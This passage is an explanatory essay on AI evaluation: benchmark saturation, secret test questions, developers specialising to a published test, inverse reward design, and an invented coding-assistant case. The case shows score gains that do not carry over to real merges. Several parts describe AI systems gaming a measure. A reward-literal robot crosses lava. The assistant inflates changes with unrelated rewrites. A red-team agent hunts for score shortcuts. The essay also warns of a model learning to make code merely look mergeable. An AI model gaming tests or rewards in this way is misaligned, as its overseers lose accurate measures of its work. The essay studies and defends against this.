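That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. They replaced the number of questions with its square root so that very large tests wouldn't dominate. Suppose a test has 2,500 questions, and the best and fifth-best models score 90% and 86%. The formula treats the test as though it had 50 questions, and the index is 0.68. With all 2,500, it would be practically zero. When they used the full number of questions, the benchmarks kept roughly the same order, but only 18.3% stayed in the same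 saturation band, out of five. The choice also affects their finding that larger tests saturate less, because the formula gives larger tests a lower index for the same gap in scores.

Benchmarks can also saturate quickly. The study cites ARC-AGI as one that had long remained unsaturated, but by November 2026 three leading models were tied on its first version.

A rule that retires a benchmark once scores saturate would miss a worse failure, in which models' scores still differ but their ranking no longer reflects what the benchmark was meant to measure. Developers should therefore also set a limit on how far scores may drift from a held-out check before they retire the benchmark.

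### Whether secrecy is enough

Many developers hope to avoid these problems by keeping the test questions secret. Akhtar and colleagues found no significant difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and warn designers not to rely on secrecy alone. The evidence is thin, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been highly saturated, that result would occur by chance about one time in 14, given the overall rate of 29 in 60.

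Saturation is also a poor way to judge whether keeping test questions secret has worked. Secrecy is meant to stop models from memorising answers, and a test that prevents this completely can still saturate because models have become good at the task. Secrecy is still worthwhile as protection against leaks. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that Google keeps 432 of the exam's 544 questions private and runs the tests without internet access.

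A stronger objection to relying on secret questions is that developers have a reason to specialise even if no question leaks, as Truong, Wang and colleagues argue in *Strategic Evaluation*. If everyone knows that a test covers mathematics and coding in English, a company can raise its score by training on those and neglecting, say, medical advice in Swahili. The higher score reflects real skill, and new questions of the same kind will confirm it. The paper proves that when an evaluator doesn't know about every task that matters, no fixed and published set of tasks can guarantee that developers will work on the tasks left out.

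Its proposed remedy is to keep the *kinds* of task secret too, and draw them at random. A company that doesn't know which kinds will be drawn has to prepare for anything it thinks might be on the test. It may even prepare for tasks the evaluator never thought of, because it can't be sure the evaluator missed them.

This advantage fades as companies see more of the test. Suppose N different tasks matter and the evaluator has revealed m of them in total, counting repeats. Even if a company starts with the right idea of what matters, Truong and colleagues can only guarantee that the loss to society from specialisation is at most

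4B × m / (m + N)

where B is the largest difference in score that two models could have on any task. The loss can never exceed B anyway, so the guarantee is informative only while m is less than a third of N. With 1,000 tasks and 25 drawn per round, that is 13 rounds. Drawing 100 per round would make each score more reliable, but the guarantee would run out after three. If scores on single tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is about 6 points with 25 tasks and 3 points with 100.

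Nobody knows N for real uses of AI, and a company that expects next year's test to resemble this year's will specialise no matter how the evaluator draws the tasks. The evaluator therefore has to keep adding new kinds of task, because new questions of the old kinds leave the incentive to specialise unchanged. The public can suggest some of them. Rojas reports that Google is offering prizes for everyday questions that current models get wrong, which may shape later versions of its exam.

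### Treating a stated goal as evidence

Sometimes the test is sound and the stated goal is the problem. *Inverse reward design*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, can help here because it treats the reward as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as a complete description, as an ordinary agent would. It treats that evidence as good only for the conditions the designer had in mind.

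Suppose a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and for staying on dirt paths instead of grass. The designer never thought about lava, so the reward doesn't mention it. A robot that takes the reward literally will cross lava if that is the shortest route. But there was no lava where the robot trained, so the designer would have written the same reward whether they considered lava safe or dangerous. The reward is no evidence that lava is safe, so a cautious robot goes around it.

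The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the setting they know:

probability of choosing a reward ∝ exp(β × how well that reward serves the true goal in that setting)

β represents how reliably the designer picks the better option. Given the designer's choice, Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible goal.

A team might judge a coding assistant by whether its code passes the tests, when it could also have required a reviewer's approval. The team may want code that merely works or code that is also easy to maintain, and the two goals start out equally likely. As long as the assistant writes short, tidy code, both criteria lead to the same result. The team's choice of criterion is then no evidence of which goal it has, so the probability of each stays at 50%.

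The team's choice of criterion would support a different inference if the team had already seen messy code pass the tests. Suppose the tests-only criterion is then worth 0.8 to a team that wants working code and 0.3 to a team that wants maintainable code, while adding a reviewer is worth 0.6 to the first team and 0.7 to the second. With β = 5, the first team would choose tests alone 73% of the time and the second 12% of the time. Choosing tests alone would therefore make it 86% likely that the team cares only about working code.

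The method has serious limits. It covers only goals that somebody has listed, so it won't reveal an unlisted one such as maintainability. The robot's caution also makes it avoid unfamiliar ground that is harmless. The calculation becomes difficult when there are many possible rewards and goals.

Developers can use the idea without the calculation by recording the conditions in which they chose a criterion and reconsidering the criterion when those conditions change. The growing use of ChatGPT for personal advice was such a change for OpenAI's thumbs-up button.

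### A worked example

In an invented example, a company tests each version of its coding assistant on 400 tasks, and the pass rate rises from 50% to 74% over six months of hill-climbing. The company's engineers also review 200 of each version's changes to real code. The share they accept rises from 30% to 31% over the same period.

With 200 reviews per version, the true change in acceptance could be anything from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 10. Acceptance started at three-fifths of the pass rate, and if that ratio had held, acceptance would have risen by 14 points, which is outside that range. Sampling error therefore doesn't explain the shortfall. Stricter reviewing doesn't explain it either, because the reviewers accepted about 70% of the human-written changes that the company mixed into each sample.

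To find the cause, engineers then re-mark the answers by hand. Next, the team runs both versions on 400 new tasks from the kind of work the reviewers see.

| Measure | Old version | New version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pass rate | 50% | 74% | 24 points |
| Same answers, marked by hand | 52% | 72% | 20 points |
| New tasks, marked by hand | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Accepted by reviewers | 30% | 31% | 1 point |

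Faulty scoring accounts for about 4 of the 24 points, and wear for another 10. A further 9 points are real gains in working code, but these gains did not lead to more accepted changes. These figures are rough because each gain has a margin of error of around 7 points, even with 400 tasks.

The first two problems are easy to fix. The team corrects the faulty tests and replaces a quarter of the tasks with recent ones every month. To understand the third problem, the team reads the reviewers' reasons for rejecting code that works. The most common new complaint is that the assistant rewrites code unrelated to the fault. The average change has grown from 40 lines to 110, and length has never been part of the score.

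The team restates the goal as a fix that an engineer will merge after less than ten minutes of editing. It makes the reviewers' acceptance rate the main criterion for release and uses length only as a warning sign. It does not penalise long changes, because the assistant might then learn to squeeze its code into fewer, less readable lines.

Reviews take too long for everyday use. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 31% to 41%, the team needs about 360 reviews of each version, which takes 120 hours per version at 20 minutes a review. Detecting a rise of 5 points would take about 1,400 reviews of each version. So the team keeps using the repaired tests and two other coding benchmarks for daily hill-climbing, and asks for reviews only of versions it might release. It doesn't train on the reviewers' verdicts, so they remain a held-out check.

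Under the new criterion, a version is ready for release if reviewers accept significantly more of its changes than of the current version's. It must also solve a set of routine tasks on all four of four attempts at least as often as the current version, and cost no more per accepted change. Before adopting the new daily tests, the team gives a coding agent a day to raise the score by any means, then fixes the shortcuts the agent finds.

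The team also decides in advance to retire the daily tests if their pass rate has risen by 20 points and the reviews rule out a 10-point gain in acceptance. With 360 reviews per version, ruling out a gain that large requires an observed gain of less than about 3 points. The old tests would have been retired under this rule, since their pass rate rose by 24 points while acceptance rose by 1.

The team will need to monitor the acceptance rate too, because choosing versions by it may produce an assistant that is better at making changes look easy to merge. A reviewer with 20 minutes can miss a fault that appears months later, so the team also counts how many accepted changes engineers have to undo within six months.
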